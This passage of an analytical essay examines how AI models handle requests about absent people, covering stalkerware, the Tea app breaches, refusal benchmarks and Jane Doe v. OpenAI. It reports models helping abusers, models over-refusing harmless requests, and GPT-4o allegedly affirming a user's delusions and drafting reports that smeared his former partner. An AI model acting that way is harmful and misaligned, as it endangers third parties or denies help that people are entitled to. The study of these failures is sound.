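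Spouses have no general duty to supervise each other, so consent matters most here. Many couples willingly share their locations, and an assistant can suggest that the other spouse turn on sharing from her own phone, where she can see it and stop it. Her consent then becomes the transmission principle, as with the forwarded letter. A spouse with dementia who gets lost is an exception, because they may no longer be able to consent and their carer has a duty to protect them.

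A person can know about an alert without consenting to it. A husband who insists on the alert and demands an explanation each time it goes off may control his wife more effectively because she knows about it. Jadhav and colleagues note that a victim who discovers a monitoring app may be unable to get rid of it, since the abuser can take the phone and reinstall the app or force her to reinstall it. An assistant that checks only whether the spouse knows would miss this kind of abuse.

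### Secrecy as evidence

Nearly everyone who wants to monitor someone can give a sympathetic reason. *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Tseng, Bellini and colleagues, 2020) studied five online forums where people discussed monitoring a partner, three of them about investigating infidelity. *So-called privacy breeds evil* analysed 556 stories about such surveillance from public infidelity forums. Many of the writers justified what they had done while also boasting about it or advising others on how to avoid detection.

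People who post on these forums may be unusually keen to defend themselves, but their stories show why a stated motive is weak evidence. Some were probably telling the truth about being hurt or deceived, and they were still spying on a partner.

Asking for secrecy is more revealing because honest people usually need it less. A husband who worries about his wife's drive home loses little by telling her about the alert, but one who expects her to object would lose the alert by telling her.

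Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who want an alert on a partner's phone are trying to control the partner. If 90% of them and 90% of the others say they are worried about the partner's safety, the controlling share of those who give this reason is still 10%. If 70% of the controlling group want the alert hidden, compared with 5% of the others, then 70 controlling people and 45 others ask for secrecy, and the controlling share of those who ask is 61%. These figures are invented, but a request for secrecy is always better evidence than a stated motive if its frequency differs more between the two groups.

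Secrecy is also a reason to decline, even if the asker means well. The spouse can't object to an alert she doesn't know about, and if she finds it later, she may be left with the fear of being watched that Calo describes.

#### When the victim needs secrecy

The test can fail badly for victims of abuse. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, explain that victims should document abuse discreetly, because an abuser who notices may become more violent or delete the evidence. An assistant that treated all secrecy as suspicious would turn away victims who were following this advice.

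It helps to consider what the user is hiding. A woman who saves threatening messages from her own phone and keeps copies at a friend's house is hiding a record of what her husband did to her, not tracking his movements. An assistant can help her without suggesting that she tell him about it.

The opening request is harder. A woman who plans to leave a violent husband may want an alert when his phone leaves the house, so she knows when she can pack. She is asking to monitor her spouse secretly, exactly as an abuser might. If 30 of the 45 honest people in the example are in her position, two-thirds of the honest people whom the assistant refuses are those a refusal could harm most.

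But relying on a hidden alert is also dangerous for her. Her husband might find it, or go out without his phone and come back while she is packing. A victims' advocate can help her plan a departure that doesn't depend on his phone. An assistant can therefore refuse all requests to set up hidden alerts, and offer this help to anyone who mentions being afraid. It doesn't have to decide who is telling the truth, since an abuser who invents the same story will get only advice about leaving safely.

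This still leaves the woman worse off if she can't reach an advocate. Prakash and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology-facilitated abuse, their term for using technology to control, watch or harm someone.

### Dual-use apps and stalkerware

Software companies faced this problem before AI assistants did. *Stalkerware* is software that lets someone secretly watch another person through that person's phone. A *dual-use app* has an ordinary purpose, such as finding a lost phone, but an abuser can also use it to track a partner.

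In 2018, Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, in *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, published the first detailed study of these apps. They found thousands that an abuser could use, most of them dual-use. They sorted the apps in official stores into three groups:

- *personal tracking*, such as finding one's own phone
- *mutual tracking*, for couples, relatives and friends
- *subordinate tracking*, for children and employees

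An app for tracking a child or an employee gives the watcher control over someone who isn't expected to refuse. A husband who installs a child-tracking app on his wife's phone gets the powers its designers meant for the parent of a young child. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites earlier research that found that several apps were advertised both for monitoring children and for spying on partners.

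Chatterjee and colleagues also wrote to the apps' customer support staff while posing as abusers. Some staff warned them not to spy on a partner, but others condoned it. The researchers then tested 40 apps that claimed to detect spyware, and none adequately flagged the dual-use apps. This is understandable, because an app for finding a lost phone is the same software whether or not the person carrying the phone agreed to it.

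After the study, Google tightened its enforcement against couple-tracking apps and extended its restrictions on advertisements and searches. But safeguards like these may work less well in some languages than in others. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) covered dual-use apps in 15 languages, and Prakash and colleagues cite it as evidence that adapting to other languages can get around app stores' safeguards. An assistant that learned to recognise requests to monitor someone mainly from English examples could have the same weakness.

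Google banned stalkerware from its store in October 2020, but sellers also distribute it through their own websites. Jadhav and colleagues examined 8,428 samples of Android stalkerware collected up to December 2022, and 79% first appeared after 2020. The researchers found little evidence that changes to Android had reduced what the software could do. Their samples include many versions of the same apps and predate Android 14, which introduced stricter controls.

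The number of victims is uncertain. Jadhav and colleagues cite a report by the security company Kaspersky, which found more than 31,000 people affected by stalkerware in 2023. The real total is probably much higher, because a security company can count only the phones it can check. Many abusers also need no special software. According to a US government survey cited in *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), 13.5% of American women and 5.2% of men have been stalked by an intimate partner, but these figures include stalking without any technology.

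Demand for spyware persists. ASPI's *Digitally watched without consent* (2026) describes reports from April that thousands of men had joined groups on the messaging app Telegram to buy software for secretly monitoring their partners.

### SpyFone and the legal line

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged in a 2021 complaint that Scott Zuckerman and his company, which traded as SpyFone, sold apps that let buyers monitor a device without its owner's knowledge. The apps allegedly collected photos, messages, web histories and locations, and buyers had to disable security protections on the device to use them.

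Zuckerman and the company settled under an order that bans them from offering, promoting or selling any surveillance app or service, and requires a security programme with outside assessments for any business they run. Zuckerman later asked the FTC to cancel or weaken the order, but the commissioners refused by two votes to none in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner’s Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) reports that they cited his failure to comply with the order, including alleged failures in 2023 to protect sensitive data. In *A Preventive Win for Survivor Safety* (2025), NNEDV, an American network of domestic violence organisations, welcomed the decision as a victory for survivors.

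The FTC's case rested largely on secrecy, and it targeted the seller even though the buyers did the spying. A developer whose assistant set up hidden monitoring would be in a position somewhat similar to the seller's. But the settlement binds only Zuckerman and his company, and no court tested the allegations. It also doesn't establish when a parent or an employer may track a phone.

The complaint refers to the device's *owner*, but it is more useful for an assistant to ask whether the person carrying the phone knows about the alert. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that an abuser may own the victim's phone. A husband who bought his wife's phone could truthfully tell an assistant that the owner knows.

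### What happens when victims ask chatbots for help

Victims often ask assistants how to find out whether someone is watching them and what to do about it. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues tested the advice victims might get in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026). They took 2,797 questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking, then examined the answers from Google searches and other Reddit users. In September 2025 they put 50 of the questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors of domestic violence, HopeChat and Ruth.

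They called advice damaging if it might increase the danger or destroy evidence. For example, if someone follows the sensible-sounding advice to delete a tracking app, the abuser may notice that the tracking has stopped and become violent.

| Source of advice | Answers checked | Share with damaging advice |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant web pages | 236 | 17.3% |
| Relevant Reddit threads | 30 | 13.3% |
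| Five chatbots | 250 | 19.6% |

The chatbots may not have been worse than the web pages, because the researchers counted every chatbot answer but left out irrelevant pages and threads, and the Reddit figure comes from only four threads. The general-purpose chatbots were also much better at giving steps that a victim could follow, which helps when the advice is good but makes bad advice easier to carry out.

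Prakash and colleagues found problems more often. They gathered 193 questions from Reddit, Quora and earlier research, 139 of which seemed to come from victims. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts checked GPT-4o's answers to all 139 victim questions and the other models' answers to 43 of them, and judged 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe.

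The share of answers that Prakash and colleagues rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. These rates are higher than Tabassum and colleagues' partly because Prakash and colleagues also counted missing warnings. The most common omission, recorded 88 times, was a warning not to alert the abuser while gathering evidence. All four models have been available for more than a year, and newer ones may do better.

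Victims may not notice when an answer leaves something out. Prakash and colleagues asked 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse to rate some of the answers. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between the answers that the experts considered perfect and the rest, although only 22 were perfect. Participants did raise the danger of retaliation 72 times. One said that getting a separate phone plan could start an argument about why she wanted it.

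### What happens when abusers ask

Prakash and colleagues also tested the models on 54 questions that might have come from abusers, including one about which spyware works on a particular phone. All four models gave some answers that could help an abuser. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the questions, but the experts seem to have checked only six of these questions for each, so this is weak evidence about how often they fail.

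The researchers used the same template for every question, and for GPT-4o and Claude it began by saying that the user was a victim of abuse. The requests for spyware therefore came with a claim that a dishonest abuser might also make. The researchers didn't repeat the questions without that claim, so we don't know how much it affected the answers.

In December 2025, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch asked six AI systems to write short messages in which an abuser justified his behaviour, such as tracking a woman who had told him to stop (*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, 2026). Each system received 1,600 prompts, which varied the relationship, the type of abuse, whether the woman had ever consented and how strongly she had objected.

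Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash each refused fewer than 1% of the prompts. ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97%, but both complied more often when the victim was a partner than when the victim was a stranger. ChatGPT wrote the justification for 15.3% of prompts about a wife or live-in partner and 3.4% of those about a stranger. For Claude, the figures were 9.4% and 0.3%, with 320 prompts in each group.

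To isolate the effect of the relationship, Lyu and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of prompts that were otherwise identical. Calling the victim a partner instead of a stranger or an acquaintance made ChatGPT 4.4 times as likely to comply, and Claude 10.8 times. The researchers chose many of the situations because the systems had already failed in them, so these ratios don't describe ordinary use.

Marriage can be a reason to think that location sharing is mutual only when an assistant doesn't know whether the spouse agreed. In these prompts, the woman had shown discomfort or clearly objected, so the word "wife" should have made no difference. Claude's failures are consistent with its having taken marriage as a sign of agreement, because 37 of the 54 involved monitoring, the only behavior in the study that many couples also agree to.

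The study has limits. A message that excuses tracking gives an abuser something to say to his victim, but doesn't help him track her. A novelist or a counsellor might also want such a message. In most of Claude's failures, the message came with a warning. Counting only messages without a warning lowers its failure rate from 3.4% to 0.7%. Lyu and colleagues tested only English prompts. They also began a new conversation for each prompt, so they couldn't measure how a system responds when the danger grows over months.

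### The same question from both sides

Victims and abusers often need the same facts. A woman who fears her husband's reaction might ask, "Would someone notice if I removed a tracking app?", while the husband might ask, "Would someone notice a tracking app?" An abuser can also ask the first question, or say, perhaps sincerely, that his wife is the one spying on him.

Tabassum and colleagues found 242 forum questions with abusive intent, about 8% of the questions about technology-facilitated abuse, and left them out of their tests. This is one of the few measurements that resemble *p*, the share of askers who mean harm. But a language model sorted the questions, and it could detect abusive intent only if the post revealed it. People who post on a stalking forum may also differ from people who ask an assistant.

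Even if the true share of abusers among the people asking were 8%, refusing all of these questions would usually be a mistake. Advice on checking one's own phone adds little harm, since victims' organisations already publish it. If the harm from an abuser who reads it is five times the benefit to a victim, the earlier calculation gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. Since 8% is below that, answering is still better. Software that secretly reports a partner's location could do far more harm, so its threshold would be much lower.

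An assistant can answer these requests without first deciding who the victim is. It can explain how people check their own phones for monitoring, and decline to help anyone secretly monitor a phone that another person carries. This rule is imperfect, because a husband may be holding his wife's phone when he asks about "my phone", and advice on detecting a tracker also tells him what she might look for. But withholding that advice would deny it to every victim who asks, while a persistent abuser could find it elsewhere.

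Stricter safeguards can also hurt victims. When Lyu and colleagues began their prompts by telling the systems to treat support for digital abuse as harmful under a European law, all six systems refused almost everything. They didn't test whether the same instruction would make the systems refuse victims who describe the abuse to get help.

There is already some evidence of this problem. HopeChat, a chatbot built for survivors, declined to answer questions about stalking and harassment that didn't mention domestic violence. When asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude suggested that feeling watched might be a sign of a mental health condition before it addressed the danger. A victim whose partner keeps telling her she is imagining things might stop looking for help after an answer like that.

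Tabassum and colleagues recommend that assistants separate low-risk steps from those that an abuser could notice or that can't be undone. A victim can then write down what has happened and contact an advocate before she changes a password or removes an app. If there is spyware on her phone, the abuser may be able to read the conversation, so the assistant can first suggest that she continue on a device he has never had access to, such as a public library computer.

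## Vetting a stranger: the Tea app and the cost of suspecting the asker

Many women look up a man before a first date, which is the best time to learn that he is violent. What they might type into an assistant, such as a full name and a city, can look just like a stalker's request. In most of the cases so far, the careful choice was to withhold something about the absent person, but when the asker is vetting a date, withholding it can put her in danger.

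Dating companies could do more of the checking themselves. The Markup's *Dating App Rape Survivors File Lawsuit Accusing Hinge, Tinder of “Accommodating Rapists”* (2025) reports that survivors are suing, arguing that the apps could remove serial rapists but don't. These are allegations, but a woman who believes them has good reason to do her own research.

### How Tea worked

Tea is an app on which women share what they know about men they are dating or might date. It follows the model of Are We Dating the Same Guy?, a network of Facebook groups that Paola Sanchez started in 2022. To join, a user uploaded a picture of her face or her ID so the company could check that she was a woman, according to 404 Media's *How Tea’s Founder Convinced Millions of Women to Spill Their Secrets*. According to ABC 17 News, she could then post a man's photograph, usually copied from social media or a dating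 app, and other women could reply with warnings. The app also let her search public records and look for the same picture elsewhere online.

A Tea user could learn that a man was married, was using someone else's photographs or had a conviction for assault. In July 2025 Tea reached the top of Apple's App Store chart, and the next month the company told 404 Media that more than 7 million women used it. Many women clearly wanted the service, but nobody seems to have measured how many dangerous dates it prevented.

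A search of public records isn't enough to vet a stranger, as some invented figures show. Suppose women look up 1,000 men, 20 of whom are dangerous, and 5 of those 20 have a conviction that a search would find. Suppose also that 10 of the other 980 share a name with a convicted man. The search then produces 15 matches, 10 of which are for the wrong man. Of the 985 men with no match, 15 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers the risk only from 2% to about 1.5%.

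Comparing photographs and dates of birth would remove most of the wrong matches. But finding the 15 dangerous men without a record requires other women's accounts, which is the best argument for an app like Tea. In September 2026 a data broker launched a date-vetting service called Stud or Dud, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Sep '26)* (2026). If it relies on records alone, it will also miss dangerous men who don't have one.

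### The men who could not answer

Strangers' accounts are harder to check than court records. 404 Media found that posts in the Facebook groups ranged from mild complaints to accusations of physical assault. On Tea, a man couldn't see what women had written about him unless somebody showed him or he got past the check meant to keep men out.

He could complain to the company. Tori Benitez, who handled complaints for Tea in the spring of 2025, told 404 Media that when one seemed legally threatening, she would find the post and sometimes ask its author whether it was true. If the author said yes, the post stayed. Some authors sent evidence such as court documents. If the author didn't reply in time, Tea might delete the post. Tea could therefore delete a true warning because its author had stopped using the app, or keep a false one because its author repeated the claim. Benitez said that Tea's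 founder, Sean Cook, took over one complaint because he knew the man. Cook said in May 2025 that men sent three legal threats a day.

Other men paid for help getting posts about them removed. 404 Media later quoted a man at a business that offers this service, who said that he and all his representatives, also men, had Tea accounts. Tea's check that users were women had not kept them out.

Men who sue the platforms have a hard time winning. According to FindLaw, a federal judge dismissed a man's suit over posts in Are We Dating the Same Guy?, partly because of Section 230, an American law that protects online platforms from some liability for what their users post. That law doesn't protect the person who writes a post. According to Michigan Public (2025), the woman who started an anonymous list of men in the media industry accused of sexual misconduct paid six figures to settle a defamation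 suit by one of the men.

A rival app, TeaOnHer, let men post about women. Its terms prohibited users from posting information about other people without their explicit consent (Reason, 2025). Few women would have agreed to appear on it, so the app could hardly have worked if its users had followed this rule.

### The breaches that exposed the women

Tea confirmed that intruders had accessed about 72,000 of its stored images in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025). About 13,000 were selfies or photographs of IDs that users had submitted for verification, and the other 59,000 came from posts, comments and direct messages. Tea said the breach affected only users who had joined before February 2024 and exposed no email addresses or phone numbers.

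That statement covered only the first breach. A second one the same month exposed private conversations (more than a million, according to 404 Media), including some about abortions and cheating partners. In August, 404 Media's reporters found a third exposure, which revealed the names, phone numbers and payment details of women Tea had paid to promote it. People on the forum 4chan had already used the leaked pictures to humiliate the women in them.

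Tea had collected those pictures to protect its users from men posing as women. Now strangers could look up the women who had joined to check on other people. Volokh saw this danger in checking askers more carefully.

Apple removed both apps from its store in October 2025. It cited failures of content moderation and user privacy and an excessive number of complaints, according to 404 Media's *Apple Removes Women Dating Safety App from the App Store*. Tea stayed available on Android and opened a website in early 2026. According to Global Dating Insights, an outside company now checks new users, who must submit either a selfie video or a photograph with a government ID.

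A federal court in California is handling the main lawsuits over the breaches together. Bloomberg Law's *Tea Dating Advice Data Breach Victims Drop Claim Against X Corp* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the women suing dropped a claim that X had made the leak worse but continued their case against Tea. The next month Tea asked the court to dismiss the case, and no ruling seems to have been reported. MLex's *Tea dating app moves to dismiss amended privacy complaint related to breach* (2026) summarises two of Tea's arguments: that the women rely on speculative future harms rather than a concrete injury, and that a driver's licence number is not a motor vehicle record under the Driver's Privacy Protection Act. In Calo's terms, a woman who is afraid of what someone will do with her picture has already suffered a subjective harm, but a court may require more than that before it lets her sue.

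### The woman's request and the man's

A woman might ask an assistant whether the man she is meeting on Friday has a history of violence, and the man might paste in an anonymous post about himself and ask which woman wrote it.

The woman needs to know whether his name and photograph belong together, and whether any court record of violence is his. She doesn't need his home address, so an assistant can leave it out without making her less safe. It should also warn her that a matching name may belong to someone else and that a clean search proves little. A stalker could falsely claim to have a date on Friday to get the same answer, but a list of convictions is much less useful to him than an address.

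The man may have a real grievance, because he can lose friends or a job over a false accusation. But if the assistant names the author and he is violent, she is in danger. Sanchez told 404 Media that a man who wanted to stop her groups threw a rock through the window of her family's home, and that men were organising to dox the members. Without deciding whether the accusation is true, an assistant can help him write to the app or prepare for a meeting with a lawyer, who may be able to ask a court for the author's identity.

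### What it costs to suspect the wrong person

If the assistant refuses to help a woman vet a man, she will probably still go on the date, knowing less about him than she could have. Refusing can therefore also put someone at risk, and that risk may be as serious as the harm the refusal was meant to prevent.

The refusal can also be insulting. In the earlier comparison, the insult was small relative to the other quantities, but some people will feel it more than others. If a survivor explains that a man assaulted her and the assistant replies with a reminder about his privacy, she may reasonably think it doubts her story.

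People may then learn to hide their reasons. In the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 people who wrote "she has blocked me everywhere" meant harm. Suppose an assistant refuses everyone who writes it, and people find out. If 45 of the 50 harmful askers leave the sentence out next time, but only 190 of the 950 honest ones do, 5 harmful and 760 honest askers still write it. The harmful share of those refused falls from 5% to about 0.7%, so the assistant is refusing almost entirely honest people, and the harmful askers are harder to spot.

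This drawback is greatest if harmful askers adapt faster than honest ones, which seems likely because they have more to hide. Nobody seems to have measured how often people change their story after a refusal. Honest askers who learn to say less also get less help, since an assistant can't suggest a victims' advocate to a woman who no longer mentions that she is afraid. Asking people directly about their purpose would also teach them to say less. Under OpenAI's written rules, its assistant should not ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

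Suspicion may also burden honest people unequally. If an assistant's guess about an asker's intent depends on their dialect, name or gender, some honest people will have to explain themselves repeatedly while others never do.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

Suppose an assistant suspects an honest woman of being a stalker but hides its suspicion perfectly and helps her anyway. Has it still wronged her? Philosophers call this alleged wrong *doxastic wronging*, or wronging someone by what one believes about them.

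In *Doxastic Wronging*, Basu and Schroeder (2018) defend the idea with the example of a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. He gets through a reception without a drink, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells it, and he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. She has said and done nothing, and the smell is real evidence, yet it seems natural for him to feel wronged.

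In *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, Basu (2018) argues that beliefs can wrong people even when they are neither careless nor hostile. Her hardest case is a "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs the evidence may support because the world is unjust. If she is right, an assistant that assumed an asker was a stalker because of his gender or background could wrong him even if its statistics were accurate.

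Defenders of *moral encroachment*, including Renée Bolinger, hold that moral considerations can affect whether a belief is justified. On a common version, a person needs more evidence for a belief when being wrong would do somebody a serious injustice. A faint smell of smoke might justify believing that a neighbour is having a barbecue, but not that he is burning down his house for the insurance. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2020) distinguishes moral encroachment from doxastic wronging, which she bases on the role beliefs play in our relationships.

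In *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, Marušić and White (2018) clearly state an objection to both ideas, although they think beliefs can wrong people. It may be unkind to think that a man has been drinking, but that has no bearing on whether he has. Moral considerations therefore look like the wrong kind of reason for or against a belief. And if the evidence is too weak to support the belief, the moral objection seems unnecessary.

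Enoch and Spectre go further in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. They deny that a belief itself can wrong someone, though they accept that things connected with it can, such as ending a relationship because of drinking that never happened.

The dispute matters here because an assistant can decline a request without believing anything bad about the asker, as the earlier comparison showed. Basu's complaint doesn't obviously apply then, since nobody has concluded that this asker is a stalker. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but if an assistant recorded "this user is a stalker" in its notes, that would be close enough to a belief for an honest user to object. An estimate that 5% of such requests are harmful seems different, because it leaves open whether this asker intends harm.

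Moral encroachment supports caution about both suspecting and trusting the asker. Mistaking an honest woman for a stalker is a serious error, and so is mistaking a stalker for an honest man, because the absent person suffers for it. Either belief therefore needs strong evidence. An assistant will often have too little evidence for either, which is a good reason to choose a response that doesn't depend on them.

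Enoch and Spectre's view is the least favorable to such a system. If the wrong lies in what somebody does, an assistant's refusal is no better for being made without suspicion. The honest asker can still complain that she lost help she needed, that the wording was insulting, or that other people got an answer to the same question. I think this view is the most useful of the three for designing an assistant, because a developer can check each of these complaints without settling what a model believes.

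### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request an *over-refusal*. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, was an early test for it. Its safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, look dangerous. Two of its ten groups of safe prompts concern privacy, but those prompts are about public figures and organisations or fictional characters, not ordinary people who might be in danger.

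More cautious models used to tend to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 models in which safety scores and over-refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. More recent results depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates for several recent models on XSTest and on FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that are harder to tell from harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biological research.

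| Harmless prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% to 2.8%, depending on the model |
| FalseReject | 15.2% to 45.2%, depending on the model |
| Benign biology prompts in *RefusalBench* | 20.0% on average |

The low figures for XSTest show that developers have largely fixed the mistakes it tests for, but not that over-refusal has gone away. In *RefusalBench*, three models refused more than half of the benign prompts. GPT-5.5 refused benign prompts more often (57.9%) than borderline ones (51.9%), the opposite of what a model responding to risk would do.

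Some refusals come from a filter separate from the model that writes the answers. On another set of difficult harmless prompts, *Door-in-the-Face Requests* found that such a filter blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of them, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. A filter that only blocks requests can't offer the woman vetting a stranger a safer form of help.

None of these figures measures how often assistants turn away honest people who ask about a named person. Two other studies come closer, but they don't measure this either, because both mainly concern requests that a model may have good reason to refuse. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused fewer requests to disclose a third party's private information when they acted through a tool, such as one for sending messages. *MultiPriv* (2025) found that refusals by models that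 read images varied with the type of private information and the language.

No published test seems to measure that rate. Researchers could measure it by recruiting volunteers who agree to let assistants look them up, then sending requests about them that vary in the reason given and the facts requested. Counting both the reasonable requests that assistants refuse and the dangerous details they reveal would show whether a developer had reduced one problem only by worsening the other.

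### Whether some people get refused more

The evidence on unequal treatment is also indirect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, to complete 2,219 fragments of text about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts the user stated his race or nationality, and in others the instruction was in African American English, Singapore English or standard American English. Qwen 3 never refused, and Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was a Black man than one who said he was a white man.

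Most of these responses don't look like suspicion. Of the 1,743 that failed to complete the text, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Having to ask again is still a burden, and it fell mostly on people who had mentioned their identity. Users who said they were Black received 630 of the evasions.

Haq and Saldías also conclude that writing in a dialect sharply reduces refusals, but they mainly compare dialect users with users who stated their identity. Among users who didn't state it, Gemma 3 gave 116 evasions to prompts in African American English and 95 to those in standard English, a small difference in the opposite direction. The dialect prompts were single artificial sentences, so they may not represent how people write.

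Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open models to adopt different personas and measured how often they falsely refused tasks. On average, the models falsely refused 14.7% of tasks when playing a Black person and 12.3% when playing a white person, but 4.5% when playing a woman and 4.3% when playing a man. Personas had less effect on more capable models, and the choice of model and task mattered more than the persona. When asked to rate offensive text, for example, one Llama 2 model refused 87% of the time, while a later Llama 3.2 model refused 0.1% of the time.

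These figures are weak evidence about how models treat users, because a persona that a model adopts is different from a user who asks it for help. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can give an inaccurate count. When *Door-in-the-Face Requests* compared a similar phrase search with judged outcomes, the search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judged rate was 20.9%.

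An assistant's willingness to help may also depend on who the absent person is. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates varied with the gender, nationality and religion of the groups in its prompts. If requests about individuals show the same pattern, an assistant could protect some absent people better than others. But none of these studies tested requests to look someone up, so it is unknown whether a man and a woman who ask the same question about the person they're meeting for a date on Friday would get the same answer.

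## Signs that accumulate: Jane Doe v. OpenAI

A woman vetting a date may give an assistant only one message to judge. Other users talk to an assistant for months, and their messages together may give strong evidence of danger even if no single message does. In April 2026 a woman in San Francisco sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over one such user, her former boyfriend. She is suing under the name Jane Doe, and the public court papers don't name him.

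### What Doe alleges

*Complaint* (Doe, 2026) alleges that the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, used GPT-4o for months and became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. GPT-4o allegedly agreed, told him that powerful people were watching him and rated him a "level 10 in sanity". After Doe left him, he allegedly had it write dozens of clinical-looking reports portraying her as an abuser, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. One reportedly gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%.

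Doe says that on 28 August 2025 OpenAI's automatic system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and the company blocked it. He appealed and lost the same day. The next day OpenAI restored the account, apologised and told him the block had been a mistake. Doe wrote to OpenAI on 13 November, reporting that he was using ChatGPT to stalk her and asking for a permanent ban. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more.

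He then allegedly left her threatening voicemails. In January 2026 police arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but ordered his release on 8 April because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

Doe had no direct access to the man's chat logs when she sued. She relied on chats, documents and emails he had sent her, and attached some of them to a sworn statement (*Declaration of Jane Doe*, 2026). These are good evidence of what OpenAI told him, but weaker evidence of what its reviewer saw before restoring the account. Doe alleges that the account already contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but her evidence is a screenshot he sent about four weeks later. Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds worse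 than it probably was. Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that it refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea deprives her baby of oxygen.

The weapons flag may have been a false alarm too. The man guessed that the word "aerosolized" had triggered it, and many of his files were about breathing. If he was right, the reviewer correctly decided that he wasn't building a weapon. But he could still have been harassing somebody, and OpenAI didn't mention that possibility in its emails to him.

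### OpenAI's response and the court's order

OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit, had suspended the relevant accounts and had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). It had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February (The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*).

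Doe also asked for an emergency order in *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The order would require OpenAI to keep the man off ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and anyone else he threatened, and hand over his conversations. OpenAI had agreed only to suspend his account and take some steps against new ones.

On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the conversations by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. OpenAI's claim that it first learned of the situation in April is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November.

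As of December 2026, there seems to be no public report of what happened at the May hearing or of any later ruling. California's Judicial Council has brought several other lawsuits over GPT-4o together in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, but it is unclear whether Doe's has joined them.

One problem with the April order is that the man was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. At the hearing, OpenAI argued that barring him from all use of ChatGPT might violate his right to free speech. Volokh agrees that the concern is serious, though he thinks an emergency order may be justifiable. He adds that OpenAI could choose to block the account without raising the same constitutional problem.

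Doe may also struggle to prove that ChatGPT caused her injuries. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, called causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). The man could have left voicemails and sent accusing emails without an AI assistant. Doe's best answer is that GPT-4o let him produce far more material and made it look professional. Another lawyer, Nathan Mubasher, told the same newspaper that a person's decision to restore the account would be harder to defend than the model's behaviour.

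### What each message would have shown

This timeline is based on Doe's allegations and exhibits. The second and third columns are partly inference, because the full conversations are not public.

| Date | A single message | The whole conversation, including earlier chats | Only the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| By early August 2025 | He wants a report on a former partner | He keeps requesting reports that blame the same woman | How heavily he has used the account |
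| 28–29 August | Perhaps a remark about aerosols | A long preoccupation with breathing | The flag, the failed appeal and the reversal |
| About 31 August | Nothing | Nothing | His emails to the safety team, including a link to a report naming Doe |
| By 25 September | A request to expand a "violence list" | Whether the list names real people | The August flag |
| 13 November | Nothing | Nothing | Doe's complaint about him |
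| 31 December | A request to encode a sentence | The sentence is about the woman he has been attacking | She reported him seven weeks ago |

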